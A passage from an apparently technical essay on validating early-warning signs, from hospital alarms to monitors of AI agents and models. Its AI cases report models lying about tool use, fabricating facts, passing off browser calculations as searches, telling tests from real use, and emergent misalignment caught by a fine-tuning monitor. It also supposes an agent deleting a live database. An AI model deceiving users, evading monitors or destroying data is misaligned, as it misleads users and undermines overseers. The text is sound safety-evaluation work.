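False alarms can also make true alarms less useful. The review *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* found 48 studies that examined alerts, of which 30 reported mainly negative effects. Staff who received many false alarms began to ignore alarms, including some that could have indicated a deteriorating patient. Some staff switched the alarms off. Researchers call this alarm fatigue or alert fatigue.

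*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two possible causes of alert fatigue. People may have too much work to separate useful alerts from useless ones, or they may stop noticing an alert they have seen many times. Sending fewer, more informative alerts should help if the cause is workload, while removing repeats may be enough if the cause is repetition.

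Adding alerts could make people much less likely to accept them. *Pharmacists' Perceptions on Safety Alerts of the Drug Utilization Review* cites research in which clinicians' acceptance of alerts fell by about 30% with each additional alert during a patient's visit. If each extra alert cut the remaining acceptance by 30%, three would reduce it to about a third of its starting level (0.7³ = 0.34).

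A lack of complaints doesn't mean the alarms are working. In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, one participant reported no fatigue because staff had stopped relying on the alerts. Others said they dismissed alerts that appeared at a bad moment, such as when they had opened a patient's record to do something else.

In the running example, if engineers ignored half of the triple-call alarms at random, they would act on only 40 of the 100 failures, although the sign would still flag 80. A test on past records can't measure this loss, because nobody had to respond to the alarms.

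An engineer can estimate beforehand how much work false alarms will create. Gadhoumi, Beltran and colleagues did this for an early warning score in intensive care in *Technical considerations for evaluating clinical prediction indices* (2021), using the records of 3,410 patients, 283 of whom had an emergency such as a cardiac arrest. Calculating the score at every new measurement produced 0.19 false alarms per patient per hour. Calculating it once every two hours, from the worst readings in that period, reduced this to 0.08 with about the same sensitivity. A nurse looking after two patients during a 12-hour shift would get about two false alarms instead of nearly five.

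Gadhoumi and colleagues also point out that an alarm can come too early. Hospital staff have nothing specific to do about a cardiac arrest predicted a week ahead, and no time to respond to one predicted seconds ahead. They therefore counted an alarm as correct only if it came within a fixed period before the emergency, and treated earlier and later alarms as false. With a 12-hour period, sensitivity was about 10% lower than when any alarm before the emergency counted as correct.

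### Longer warnings of hardware failure

The chips that run AI models, called GPUs, fail often enough in large clusters for companies to try to predict it. Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings*, compared their own system, Falcon, with several others on records from the technology company ByteDance. An alarm counted as correct if it came within 48 hours before a repair ticket for the GPU. One competitor, based on a model called ChatTime, gave longer median lead times on two kinds of memory failure:

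| Failure | System | Median lead time | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remapping failure | ChatTime | 27.5 hours | 31% | 18.2% |
| Remapping failure | Falcon | 22.0 hours | 42% | 61.1% |
| Uncorrected memory errors | ChatTime | 17.9 hours | 100% | 4.7% |
| Uncorrected memory errors | Falcon | 17.3 hours | 33% | 66.7% |

For remapping failures, ChatTime gave five and a half hours more lead time than the other system, but it had a much lower positive predictive value (PPV) and caught fewer failures. Ranking the two systems by lead time alone would have favored the worse one.

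The choice is harder for uncorrected memory errors. ChatTime caught every failure but raised false alarms on 121 healthy cases. Its PPV of 4.7% implies that the test included only six failures. Falcon caught two of them, with one false alarm. If an undetected failure would ruin weeks of work, catching the other four might justify 121 unnecessary inspections. With so few failures, though, neither system's sensitivity is well established.

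Falcon also mutes repeated alarms, and without muting it performed worse on all four kinds of failure that Sun and colleagues tested. This doesn't contradict the Tufts result, because the two studies measure success differently. Sun and colleagues count a GPU failure as predicted if there was at least one alarm in the previous 48 hours, so muting the repeats usually loses nothing. The Tufts study scored every prediction, and each had to come true within eight hours.

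When ByteDance deployed a version of the system, it chose a threshold that gave few false alarms, because each alarm meant moving work off a machine and testing it. Over a month on more than 10,000 GPUs, the system raised 50 alarms, and engineers confirmed 40 of them, a PPV of 80%. The company keeps the total number of failures confidential, so outsiders can't tell how many the system missed at this threshold.

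### Evidence that appears late

Lowering the threshold can't produce a useful early warning if the early turns contain no evidence of failure. Baidya, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Evidence is Sparse*, studied failed conversations and agent runs from five datasets. Three AI models rated how relevant each turn was to the eventual failure. Only 5% to 11% of turns received a high average rating. The first of these came, on average, between 59% and 84% of the way through, depending on the dataset.

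The AI models may have overlooked subtle early signs, and no one knows whether people would have given the same ratings. But if the pattern is right, an alarm early in a run will often reflect something other than the agent's mistakes, such as the task's difficulty.

Agents are also slow to recognize their own failures. In *BAGEN* (2026), Lin, Wang and colleagues recorded runs by five leading models, then showed each model its own run one turn at a time and asked whether it could still finish within its budget of text or other resources. In failed runs, the models still answered that success was possible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. They usually warned of failure only in the last 20%.

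Even these late alarms had some value. Lin and colleagues estimated that stopping a run when the model labeled it impossible would save 28% to 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs. It would also lower the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points, because some of the stopped runs would have succeeded.

A monitor's detection rate can overstate its usefulness if it relies on evidence that appears late in a run. *PrefixGuard* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared monitors on four sets of agent tasks, allowing false alarms on up to 10% of successful runs. On three of the sets, two older methods caught between 81% and 100% of failures, but mostly just before the end. Across all the older methods and tasks, the average lead time was only 3% to 12% of the run, compared with 15% to 39% for the paper's new monitor, PrefixGuard. In a run of 37 steps, the average length on one set of tasks,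 that is about 1 to 4 steps of warning for the older methods and about 6 to 14 for PrefixGuard.

Huang and colleagues measured these lead times from the end of the run because their data didn't record when each failure began, so some alarms may have come after the failure had started. They also trained versions of PrefixGuard to look further ahead. These versions always gave longer lead times but sometimes caught fewer failures.

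A monitor with a long lead time can still do more harm than good if it raises too many false alarms. In a study of AI training runs by Zhao and colleagues, the best monitor in the main comparison caught 41 of 100 failing runs, with a median lead time of 60% of a run's planned length. If developers had stopped every run it flagged, they would have saved an average of 20% of the planned computing per failing run and lost an average of 17% of the planned training per healthy run. If lost training matters as much as the same amount of saved computing, stopping flagged runs is worthwhile only when more than about 46% of all runs fail (0.17 ÷ 0.37).

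### Deciding how many false alarms to accept

The right budget depends partly on how common failures are. The triple call flags 80% of failures and 5% of healthy runs, which gives a PPV of 13.9% when 1% of runs fail. Suppose the company improves the agent until only 0.1% of runs fail. In 10,000 runs, the sign then flags 8 of the 10 failures along with about 500 healthy runs. PPV falls to 1.6%, or about 62 false alarms for each true one. To restore it to 13.9%, the engineer would have to cut false alarms to about 0.5% of healthy runs without missing more failures.

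The budget also depends on how the harm of a false alarm compares with the benefit of a true one. Medical researchers combine the two in a measure called net benefit, which *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers* gives as:

net benefit = TP/n − FP/n × t/(1 − t)

TP is the number of true alarms, FP is the number of false alarms, and *n* is the number of cases. The threshold *t* is the lowest probability of failure at which acting is worthwhile. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* explains that, in medicine, a *t* of 5% means that leaving a disease untreated is 19 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment (0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19).

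Suppose an engineer needs 10 minutes to check a flagged run, and catching a faulty repair saves 90 minutes after allowing for the check. The harm of a false alarm is then one ninth of the benefit of a true one, so *t* is 10%. If catching a faulty repair saves only 40 minutes, *t* is 20%. The triple call gives these results over 10,000 runs:

| Situation | t | True alarms in time | False alarms | Net benefit |
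|---|---|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 10% | 80 | 495 | +0.0025 |
| Each catch saves less | 20% | 80 | 495 | −0.0044 |
| Half of the true alarms come too late | 10% | 40 | 495 | −0.0015 |
| Only 0.1% of runs fail | 10% | 8 | 500 | −0.0048 |

A net benefit of +0.0025 is equivalent to catching 25 failures in 10,000 runs with no false alarms. The engineer gains 80 × 90 minutes and loses 495 × 10, a net saving of 2,250 minutes. Never raising an alarm has a net benefit of zero, and checking every run has a net benefit of −0.10 when *t* is 10%. A sign is worth using only if it beats both, which the triple call does only in the first row.

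A yes-or-no sign has a positive net benefit whenever its PPV is higher than *t*. The triple call's PPV of 13.9% is above 10% but below 20%, which explains the first two rows.

The third row accounts for lead time. An alarm that comes after the agent has started its faulty repair may save nothing, so this row counts only the 40 timely alarms as true. The table treats the 40 late alarms as harmless, but if the engineer spends 10 minutes on each of them too, net benefit falls further, to −0.0019.

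People often disagree about *t* or know it only roughly, so researchers plot net benefit over a range of values. They use this plot, called a decision curve, to check whether the sign is worth using across the whole range.

The same formula gives the highest acceptable rate of false alarms. If 1% of runs fail and the sign catches 80% of the failures in time, its net benefit falls to zero when it flags 7.3% of healthy runs at a *t* of 10%, or 3.2% at a *t* of 20%. If only half of those true alarms came in time, the limit at a *t* of 10% would drop to 3.6%. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms, but it would usually also catch fewer failures and catch them later. The engineer should calculate net benefit for each candidate threshold on the validation data, counting only timely alarms as true, and freeze the threshold with the highest value.

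## Freezing the sign and testing it on new cases

A threshold chosen on past records may work only on those records. In prospective validation, investigators fix the sign and its threshold first, then test them on new cases whose outcomes nobody has yet seen. This stops anyone from adjusting the claim to fit the results. If the new cases come from the live system, the test can also expose problems that don't appear in stored records.

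*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that reads ultrasound images of young children's swollen kidneys and predicts which children will need surgery. Its AUROC was 0.90 on images held back from the original collection. From August to December 2020, the researchers ran it on new patients without showing the doctors its predictions. The AUROC fell to 0.50, no better than guessing, because the model flagged all 523 kidneys.

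The new patients were younger, and more of them had a blocked right kidney, but adjusting for age and side barely helped. The main problem was that the original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. When the researchers saved the new images as JPEGs, AUROC rose to 0.85. They could not have found this by testing on the original images, which were all JPEGs.

### Writing down the plan and locking it

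A plan for a prospective test needs six entries. For the triple call, they could be:

| Entry | Frozen choice |
|---|---|
| Sign | Consecutive calls to the same tool with the same input, including calls that check whether another program has finished |
| Threshold | Three in a row |
| Outcome | The submitted repair fails the project's tests, and the alarm came before the first edit that is still part of it |
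| Period | The next 10,000 runs, each followed to its end |
| Analysis | Compare flagged runs with runs on similar tasks that reached the same step without a triple call |
| Pass mark | At least 10% of flagged runs fail, and at least five times as often as the comparison runs |

Suppose the triple call flags 592 of the 10,000 runs, and 70 of those later fail. The positive predictive value (PPV) is 11.8%. If 12 of 592 comparison runs fail, the flagged runs fail 5.8 times as often, so the sign meets both criteria.

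However, the 95% confidence interval for the PPV runs from 9.5% to 14.7%. If the plan had required the lower end of the interval to be above 10%, the sign would have failed. Either rule is reasonable, but an engineer who picks one after seeing the result can choose whether the sign passes.

Preregistration means publishing or locking the test plan before seeing the results. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023) says it is not common among people who build predictive models, and recommends it whenever they want a valid estimate of performance on held-out data. It matters less when a standard benchmark fixes most of the choices.

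It is easy to lock a file by recording its hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Two independent timestamping services recorded the hash of the plan for *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026), a study of how to train language model agents, so anyone can check that the plan existed before the study's last thirteen training runs began.

A timestamp can't show what the researchers had already seen. In this case, they disclosed that they had already looked at results from the test set three times, and they qualified a line in the plan that said the set was never used for any decision. They also acknowledged that their log of later changes was incomplete, which matters because readers can only weigh the changes they know about.

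The test should be scored only once. Kwong and colleagues used the new kidney images to find and repair the file problem, so those images were no longer a fair test of the repaired model. They added the images to the training data and ran a second silent trial on another 711 kidneys, where the AUROC was 0.91.

The result should be published even if the sign fails. Otherwise, readers will see only the successes, some of which will be due to chance. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026) reports a negative result. It tested whether language models accessed through shared online services give reliable readings when used as observers. The frozen plan set a threshold of 0.95 for agreement within each provider, but the best provider's median was 0.88.

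### Three things "prospective" can mean

Researchers use the word "prospective" for studies with quite different safeguards. There are three properties to look for:

- **Unseen outcomes:** nobody knew the results when the sign, threshold and analysis were fixed. This prevents investigators from fitting the claim to the results.
- **Live data:** the sign uses data as they arrive. This shows whether the inputs come in time and in the expected form.
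- **No response to the alarms:** nobody who could change the outcome sees them. This prevents the alarms from altering the failures they are supposed to predict.

A study can have any of these without the others. An engineer who locks an analysis plan and then tests it on archived runs nobody has examined has unseen outcomes but no live data. A hospital that switches on a new alert and counts its correct warnings has live data, but its doctors are responding to the alerts.

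Silent running means computing the sign on live data without showing it to anyone who could act on it, as Tufts did with the second Epic Sepsis Model. This prevents any response to the alarms. If the plan is also locked beforehand, the test has all three properties.

Ötles, Oh and colleagues ran such a test at the University of Michigan (*Mind the Performance Gap*, 2021). Their model predicted which patients would catch *Clostridioides difficile*, a bowel infection that spreads in hospitals. They had trained it on admissions from 2013 to 2017 and set its threshold using data from 2018–19. From July 2020 to June 2021, they scored every eligible patient daily and hid the scores from the staff.

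The AUROC was slightly lower than in the previous year's records. To find out why, the researchers later extracted the same year's data again, this time from the archive they had used to build the model:

| Year | Source of the data | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–20 | Research archive | 0.778 |
| 2020–21 | Research archive | 0.783 |
| 2020–21 | Live feed | 0.767 |

This splits the gap into two parts:

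total gap = gap from the passage of time + gap from the live feed

0.011 = −0.005 + 0.016

The model did no worse on the newer patients than on the older ones when both sets of data came from the archive. The drop in performance came from the live feed. Some entries reach a hospital record late, and staff can backdate others, so the archive contains information that a live model would not have had. The feed also failed completely on 10 days. Of the 8,070 inputs, 77% differed between feed and archive at least once, and differences in the patient's medication history lowered performance the most.

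These differences are small, and with only 188 infections, the confidence interval for the total gap includes zero. The model's PPV fell from 3.6% to 2.6%. Its probabilities also became less accurate, and the passage of time contributed more to that decline than the feed did.

An AI company could have the same problem if its logging software merges identical calls or adds missing ones after a run ends. A triple call that is easy to find in the stored log might then look different in the data a live monitor receives.

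*Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* points out that a silent run can also show whether a monitor is too slow or raises too many alarms to be practical. The run still has to check outcomes properly. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 studies that ran medical AI silently, but far fewer reported checking its outputs against what was clinically true of the patients. There were no formal guidelines for running such a trial.

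### Forecasting a model's misbehaviour before release

The largest prospective test of a warning sign for AI misbehaviour comes from OpenAI. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a company can forecast how often a new model will misbehave once the public uses it. The warning sign is the rate of a given misbehaviour measured before release, and the failure is its rate afterwards.

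Their method, deployment simulation, replays old conversations:

1. Take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations with the current model, with identifying information removed.
2. Cut each one off after a message from the user, and have the new model write the next response.
3. Search the new responses for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, and add any that matter to the list of categories.
4. Have another AI model grade every response for each category. The share it flags is the forecast.
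5. After release, apply the same grader to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

Ordinary safety tests use prompts that people wrote or selected to be difficult, so they can't directly show how often a failure will happen in normal use. Models can also distinguish these tests from real use. In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), GPT-5.2 classified conversations as tests or real use. It labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the ordinary test conversations, 5.4% of real ChatGPT conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones.

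Williams and colleagues forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4. Eleven involved disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime. The other nine included inventing facts and lying about tool use. They then measured the actual rates in about 700,000 conversations from March 12 to 26, 2026. They also made forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, but only after those models were in use.

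#### The case for the method

When the actual rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 92% of cases. An older test called Challenging Prompts, which uses real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, was right in 54% of the same cases.

These percentages are 12 and 7 correct answers out of 13. There are only 13 cases because the older test covers just nine kinds of disallowed content and most rates changed by less than a factor of 1.5. The cases come from three launches, and only four are from GPT-5.4, the one launch for which the team froze its forecasts before any member saw the outcomes. The simulation got all four right, and the older test got two right.

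Three of the older test's six misses were on extremism. It had found no unsafe responses about extremism in any of the models, so it predicted no change, which counted as wrong. Without these cases, the simulation would score 9 out of 10 and the older test 7 out of 10.

The 92% also has the same limitation as sensitivity, because it measures how often the simulation was right when a large change occurred. A developer who sees a forecast of a large change needs to know how often such forecasts are right. In the published rates for the same nine categories, the simulation forecast a change of at least 1.5 times in 12 cases and got the direction right in 10. That is still a good result, but the sample is again small.

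The forecast rates were often about right too. OpenAI reports that the median error was a factor of 1.5, so if a misbehaviour occurred in 15 of every 100,000 responses, a typical forecast might have been 10 in 100,000.

#### The case against it

Before looking at the outcomes, the researchers registered the claim that the simulation would beat the simple assumption that each misbehaviour would stay as common as it had been with the previous model. The results did not support this claim (p = 0.66).

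They scored each forecast by how surprising it made the actual result. If the forecast rate is *p*, and the grader flags *K* of *N* real responses, the score is:

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] ÷ N

Lower is better. The simulation had a lower score than the simple rule in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. These are some of the rates behind that result, per 100,000 responses:

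| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Hate | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The simulation's forecast for lying about tools was excellent, and the simple rule would have missed the increase. But compared with the rule, the simulation's disadvantage on fabricated facts was slightly larger than its advantage on tools. Calculator hacking accounted for most of the remaining difference between the two.

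Calculator hacking is when a model uses the web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. The simulation forecast that it would become much rarer, but it became three times as common, and the actual rate was 21 times the forecast.

Williams and colleagues traced this and most of their other large errors to the simulated setting. They had GPT-5.4 continue conversations that real users had held with GPT-5.4, so any difference from the actual rate had to come from the simulation, not from a change in what users asked. They estimate that without this source of error, the largest miss would have been a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the main cause was that the simulation's software differed from ChatGPT's. They have since replaced that software, but only later forecasts can show whether this fixed the problem.

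Predicting "no change" was hard to beat because GPT-5.4 behaved much like GPT-5.2 in many categories. The simulation came closer than that prediction in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. The method may therefore be useful for spotting large changes, but the researchers could sort the categories this way only after the release.

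#### How prospective was it?

The GPT-5.4 forecasts went through three versions. The table gives the one-sided p-value for each registered claim, where a low value favours the simulation:

| Version | Beats "no change" | Beats the older test |
|---|---|---|
| March 6, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| April 20, after release but before the team saw the outcomes | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Final, with errors corrected after the team saw the outcomes | 0.66 | 0.047 |

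The main results use forecasts that the team froze on April 20, a day before it first inspected the outcomes. By then the team had made the simulation more realistic and GPT-5.4 had already been released, so these forecasts could not have informed the decision to release it. The forecasts that existed before the release supported neither claim at the usual 5% significance level.

The final version corrects two mistakes that had favoured the simulation. One made the older test look worse than it was, and the other, a copying error, did the same to the "no change" rule. Williams and colleagues therefore say that the final comparison with the older test should not count as confirmation, although its p-value is below 0.05. They published all three versions, so readers can see how much the result depended on these changes.

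OpenAI published the early forecasts at launch in its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), which describes them as a check for worrying deterioration that the company would have investigated. The card forecast harassment in about 47 of every 100,000 responses. The revised forecast was 37 and the actual rate was 63, so the improved simulation did worse for this category.

#### Measured rates and real harm

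The same AI grader, GPT-5 Thinking, produced both the forecasts and the outcomes. If the grader misses some kind of lie, it will miss it both before and after release, so the two rates can match perfectly while the model misleads users. The study therefore tests whether OpenAI can predict what its grader will measure, not how much harm the model will do.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes such a measurement problem. The forecast for the next model showed more fabricated facts, but OpenAI suspected that removing personal details from the conversations had caused some false positives, possibly more for one model than for the other. The rates also don't account for other safeguards that can block a harmful response before a user sees it.

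As an independent check, people could grade a random sample of the real responses without seeing the forecasts or the AI grader's labels. The grader had passed earlier validation, but this sample would show whether it still agreed with people on the new model's responses.

Outsiders can't repeat the study exactly because they can't access private conversations. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports errors about 37 times as large for the kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents as for the rest. Old chats contain few long tasks with tools, so they poorly represent the conditions in which agents work.

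### The second Epic Sepsis Model in four health systems

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) evaluates the second Epic Sepsis Model on live data from four American health systems. The data cover 227,091 hospital visits, 3.3% of which involved sepsis. The researchers counted only the scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis.

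To compare the sites, they chose a threshold at each one, on the model's scale of 0 to 100, that caught 60% of the sepsis cases:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| PPV | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median lead time | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |
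| Sepsis cases left out | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

The new model did better than the first version at every site and every threshold. At the same sensitivity, the first version had a PPV of only 7% to 14%. The new model's alerts also usually came before doctors ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test, by a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours depending on the site.

The thresholds are the most useful result for anyone adopting a warning sign from elsewhere. A threshold of 14 in Michigan caught the same share of cases as a threshold of 37 at Emory. If Michigan had copied Emory's threshold, it would have missed more than 40% of its cases, and a high AUROC would not have shown this. Each site had also adjusted the model to its own past patients, so the same score did not mean quite the same thing at every site.

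The researchers derived the thresholds from the same visits they used to measure the positive predictive value (PPV), so the study doesn't show how well a threshold frozen in advance would perform on new visits. A hospital could test this by setting the threshold on the first few months of data and measuring its PPV on the next few.

The 60% sensitivity also leaves out some of the hardest cases. The model's scores are unreliable in the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so the study excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without one. At Michigan, these patients made up 30.1% of all sepsis cases. If they count as missed, the sensitivity falls to about 42% at Michigan (0.60 × 0.699) and about 54% at Emory.

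Some alerts came too early to be useful. At Oregon, a quarter of the correct alerts came more than 81 hours before the sepsis. A doctor who examined the patient after such an alert may have found nothing wrong. If an alert counted as correct only when sepsis followed within 12 hours, staff at the four sites would have had to respond to 21 to 35 alerts to find one case.

Finally, staff saw the new model's alerts, while the old model ran silently. As in the Houston test of the first version, the alerts could have caused some patients to be recorded as having sepsis, which would favour the new model. A large effect is unlikely, because the researchers found no change in the recorded rate of sepsis after the switch and the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old model. The AUROC in the silent test at Tufts, 0.86 per stay, also falls within the range for the four systems.

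The researchers would have preferred to run both models silently, but the hospitals relied on the alerts for patient care. A hospital in this position could keep its old alerts on and run the new model silently. The old alerts would still affect what doctors do, but would not favour the new model in the same way.

### Cost, delay and replacement

Prospective tests are slow, especially when failures are rare. The silent test at Michigan took almost a year. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a six-month silent run at a children's hospital that covered 1,052 admissions. Testing on live data can also require new software. The Michigan team had to build its own connections to the hospital's records because the archive received some data up to a week late.

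People may not wait for the results. Epic released the second version of its sepsis model in 2022, and 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025. The four-system study appeared in February 2026.

During a silent test, nobody can act on the warnings, even the correct ones. In the triple-call test, engineers would have saved 90 minutes on each of the 70 correct alarms and lost 10 minutes on each of the 522 false ones, so seeing the alarms would have saved them about 18 hours overall. Giving up 18 hours is a small sacrifice to find out whether the alarm works, but in a hospital, patients could die if a good warning is withheld.

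For AI systems, a more serious objection is that the model may be replaced before the test ends. OpenAI's team first looked at the GPT-5.4 outcomes on April 21, 2026, and the company published GPT-5.5's system card two days later, so a finding about GPT-5.4 alone would have been out of date almost immediately.

Investigators can shorten the wait by choosing an outcome that arrives quickly. A coding agent's repair passes or fails its tests within minutes, while a hospital may wait days to learn whether a patient has an infection. When the outcome that matters is slow, investigators can measure an earlier one that is correlated with it, as *AI as an intervention* suggests for silent trials. They then have to show separately that the earlier outcome is a valid substitute for the later one.

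Companies can also run many cases at once. Going from 500 runs a day to 5,000 would shorten the triple-call test from 20 days to two, though the audit for hidden failures would still have to wait 30 days. A two-day test also covers only two days of tasks. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next, although changes to the system's instructions may explain some of this. Spreading the runs over several weeks is therefore safer if the model will be in use that long.

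Testing the method across releases is more useful than testing one model at length. OpenAI used deployment simulation again for GPT-5.5 and later for GPT-6 Astra, where it covered more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*. Each release gives the company another chance to compare its forecasts with what happened. After ten releases, it would know how often the method gives a good forecast, even if none of the ten models were still in use.

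*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of why language models make sign errors in mathematics, shows how to learn from earlier tests without losing the benefit of a locked plan. The researchers tested the same claim on five model families in turn. They froze a separate plan for each family before they had any held-out results for it, and used what they had learned from earlier models to set sensible pass marks for later ones.

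Success on earlier models doesn't guarantee success on the next. In a retrospective test, OpenAI's method would have discovered calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 before release, but it underestimated the same behaviour 21-fold in GPT-5.4. Ma and colleagues also found that errors can be a sign of failure in one agent and of success in another.

A procedure for setting the threshold can carry over from one release to the next. For the triple call, the engineer could commit to using the first 2,000 runs of every new version to choose how many identical calls should trigger the warning, so that it flags at most 5% of healthy runs. The engineer would then freeze that number and score it on the runs that follow. The number might be three for one version and five for the next, but the engineer would be testing the same procedure each time.

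## Testing signs of failures that are rare or have never happened

The company in the running example sees about 100 faulty repairs per 10,000 runs, which is enough to test the triple call. The failures people most want warning of are much rarer, and some have never happened. A frozen threshold can't be scored if no failures occur.

### How many failures a test needs

To estimate a sensitivity *S* to within a margin *m*, with 95% confidence, an engineer needs roughly this many failures:

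n = 1.96² × S × (1 − S) ÷ m²

For a sensitivity near 80% and a margin of ten percentage points, that is 3.84 × 0.16 ÷ 0.01, or about 61 failures. Halving the margin to five points takes four times as many. The number of runs depends on how common the failure is:

| Failure rate | Runs needed for 61 failures | Time at 5,000 runs a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 6,100 | Just over a day |
| 1 in 1,000 | 61,000 | 12 days |
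| 1 in 100,000 | 6.1 million | More than three years |

The company would probably replace the agent several times before the last test finished.

A record with no failures only puts an upper limit on the likely failure rate. If each run fails independently with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 3 ÷ n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 10,000 runs without a failure, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, or 300 failures in a million runs. The same reasoning applies when a sign has flagged every failure in a small sample. If it flagged all of ten failures, its true sensitivity could be as low as 74%, and if it flagged all of three, as low as 37%.

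Suppose the company also fears that the agent will delete its live customer database, and that this happens in one run in 100,000. If the triple call flagged 80% of these runs and 5% of the others, it would raise about 6,250 false alarms for each true one. To reach a PPV of 10%, the engineer would have to cut false alarms to about one in 14,000 healthy runs. Healthy runs are plentiful, so the engineer can check that rate. By the rule of three, about 42,000 of them without a false alarm would be enough. Sensitivity is harder to measure, because that requires runs in which the agent deletes the database.

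### Failures made on purpose

When a failure is too rare to wait for, investigators can sometimes cause it deliberately. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) did this in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*. They studied emergent misalignment, in which training a language model on narrow bad examples, such as harmful medical advice, makes it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. They fine-tuned (further trained) four open models on seven datasets, built a monitor for each model from four of the datasets, and tested it on the other three.

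The monitor works like this:

1. Before fine-tuning, record the model's internal activity under instructions that express a trait, such as honesty or power-seeking, and under instructions that contradict it. The difference gives a direction for that trait. Repeat this for seven traits.
2. Every 10 training steps, give the model 115 neutral prompts and measure how far its average activity has moved along each direction.
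3. Use a statistical model to convert the seven measurements into a predicted rate of misaligned answers, and raise an alarm if the prediction exceeds 6%.

The outcome was measured from the model's behaviour rather than its internal activity. GPT-4o graded the model's answers at each checkpoint (a saved stage of training), and a checkpoint counted as dangerous if GPT-4o judged more than 6% of the answers misaligned.

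The test covered 468 checkpoints, of which 217 were dangerous. The monitor missed 4 of those and flagged 5 of the other 251, a false-positive rate of 2.0%. Its AUROC was 0.989, but its median lead time was zero steps. In the 24 runs that became dangerous, the first alarm came before the danger in four, at the same checkpoint in 16, and after it in four. The monitor therefore detects danger rather than predicting it, and Nghiem and colleagues recommend using it mainly to decide when to run slower tests of behaviour.

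All five false alarms came in runs that later became dangerous, so the 12 runs that stayed safe had none. But with only 12 safe runs, the true rate of false alarms per safe run could be as high as 22%. All 12 also used the same dataset, which was designed to misalign models but didn't in these runs.

Any fine-tuning changes a model's internal activity, so the monitor might have been detecting the training itself. To check, the researchers fine-tuned the models on questions about extreme sports, once with dangerous answers and once with sensible ones. Only training on the dangerous answers pushed models past 6%. The monitor missed 6.2% of the dangerous checkpoints and flagged 0.9% of the others, even though in one model training on the sensible answers had moved the internal activity 72% as far as training on the dangerous ones.

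Induced failures may still differ from the ones that arise in use. When Nghiem and colleagues rebuilt the monitor without the harmful-advice and extreme-sports data, it missed 68% of dangerous checkpoints. A monitor built on the original four models missed every dangerous checkpoint in a larger model. Rebuilding it with data from the larger model cut the misses to 16.4%. The monitor also failed on models that were already misaligned when fine-tuning began, and recalibrating it didn't solve the problem. A developer watching for a new kind of misalignment would have no examples to recalibrate with and might not know whether the starting model was already misaligned.

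The way an engineer causes a failure can also create the warning sign. If the engineer provokes database deletions by breaking the agent's search tool, the agent will probably repeat its searches, and the triple call will seem to predict deletions very well. Real deletions might start with an ambiguous instruction and involve no repetition. The engineer could expose this problem by causing the failure in several unrelated ways and reporting the sign's sensitivity for each.

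### Runs in which the event cannot happen

Healthy cases can be doubtful too, since a run that ended without the event might have reached it later. One remedy is to build runs in which the event is impossible. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, did this for induction, which is a capability and not a failure. Induction lets a language model continue a pattern from earlier in the text. For example, if "A B" appeared before and the model now reads "A", it predicts "B".

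Howe trained 30 small transformers (the type of network behind most language models) that differed only in their random seeds. Induction appeared suddenly in each, between steps 5,650 and 7,400. Two signs ranked the runs equally well by when this would happen:

| Sign | Rank correlation | Median lead |
|---|---|---|
| A component that looks back at the previous token has formed | 0.977 | 975 steps |
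| The training error has fallen below a threshold | 0.977 | 50 steps |

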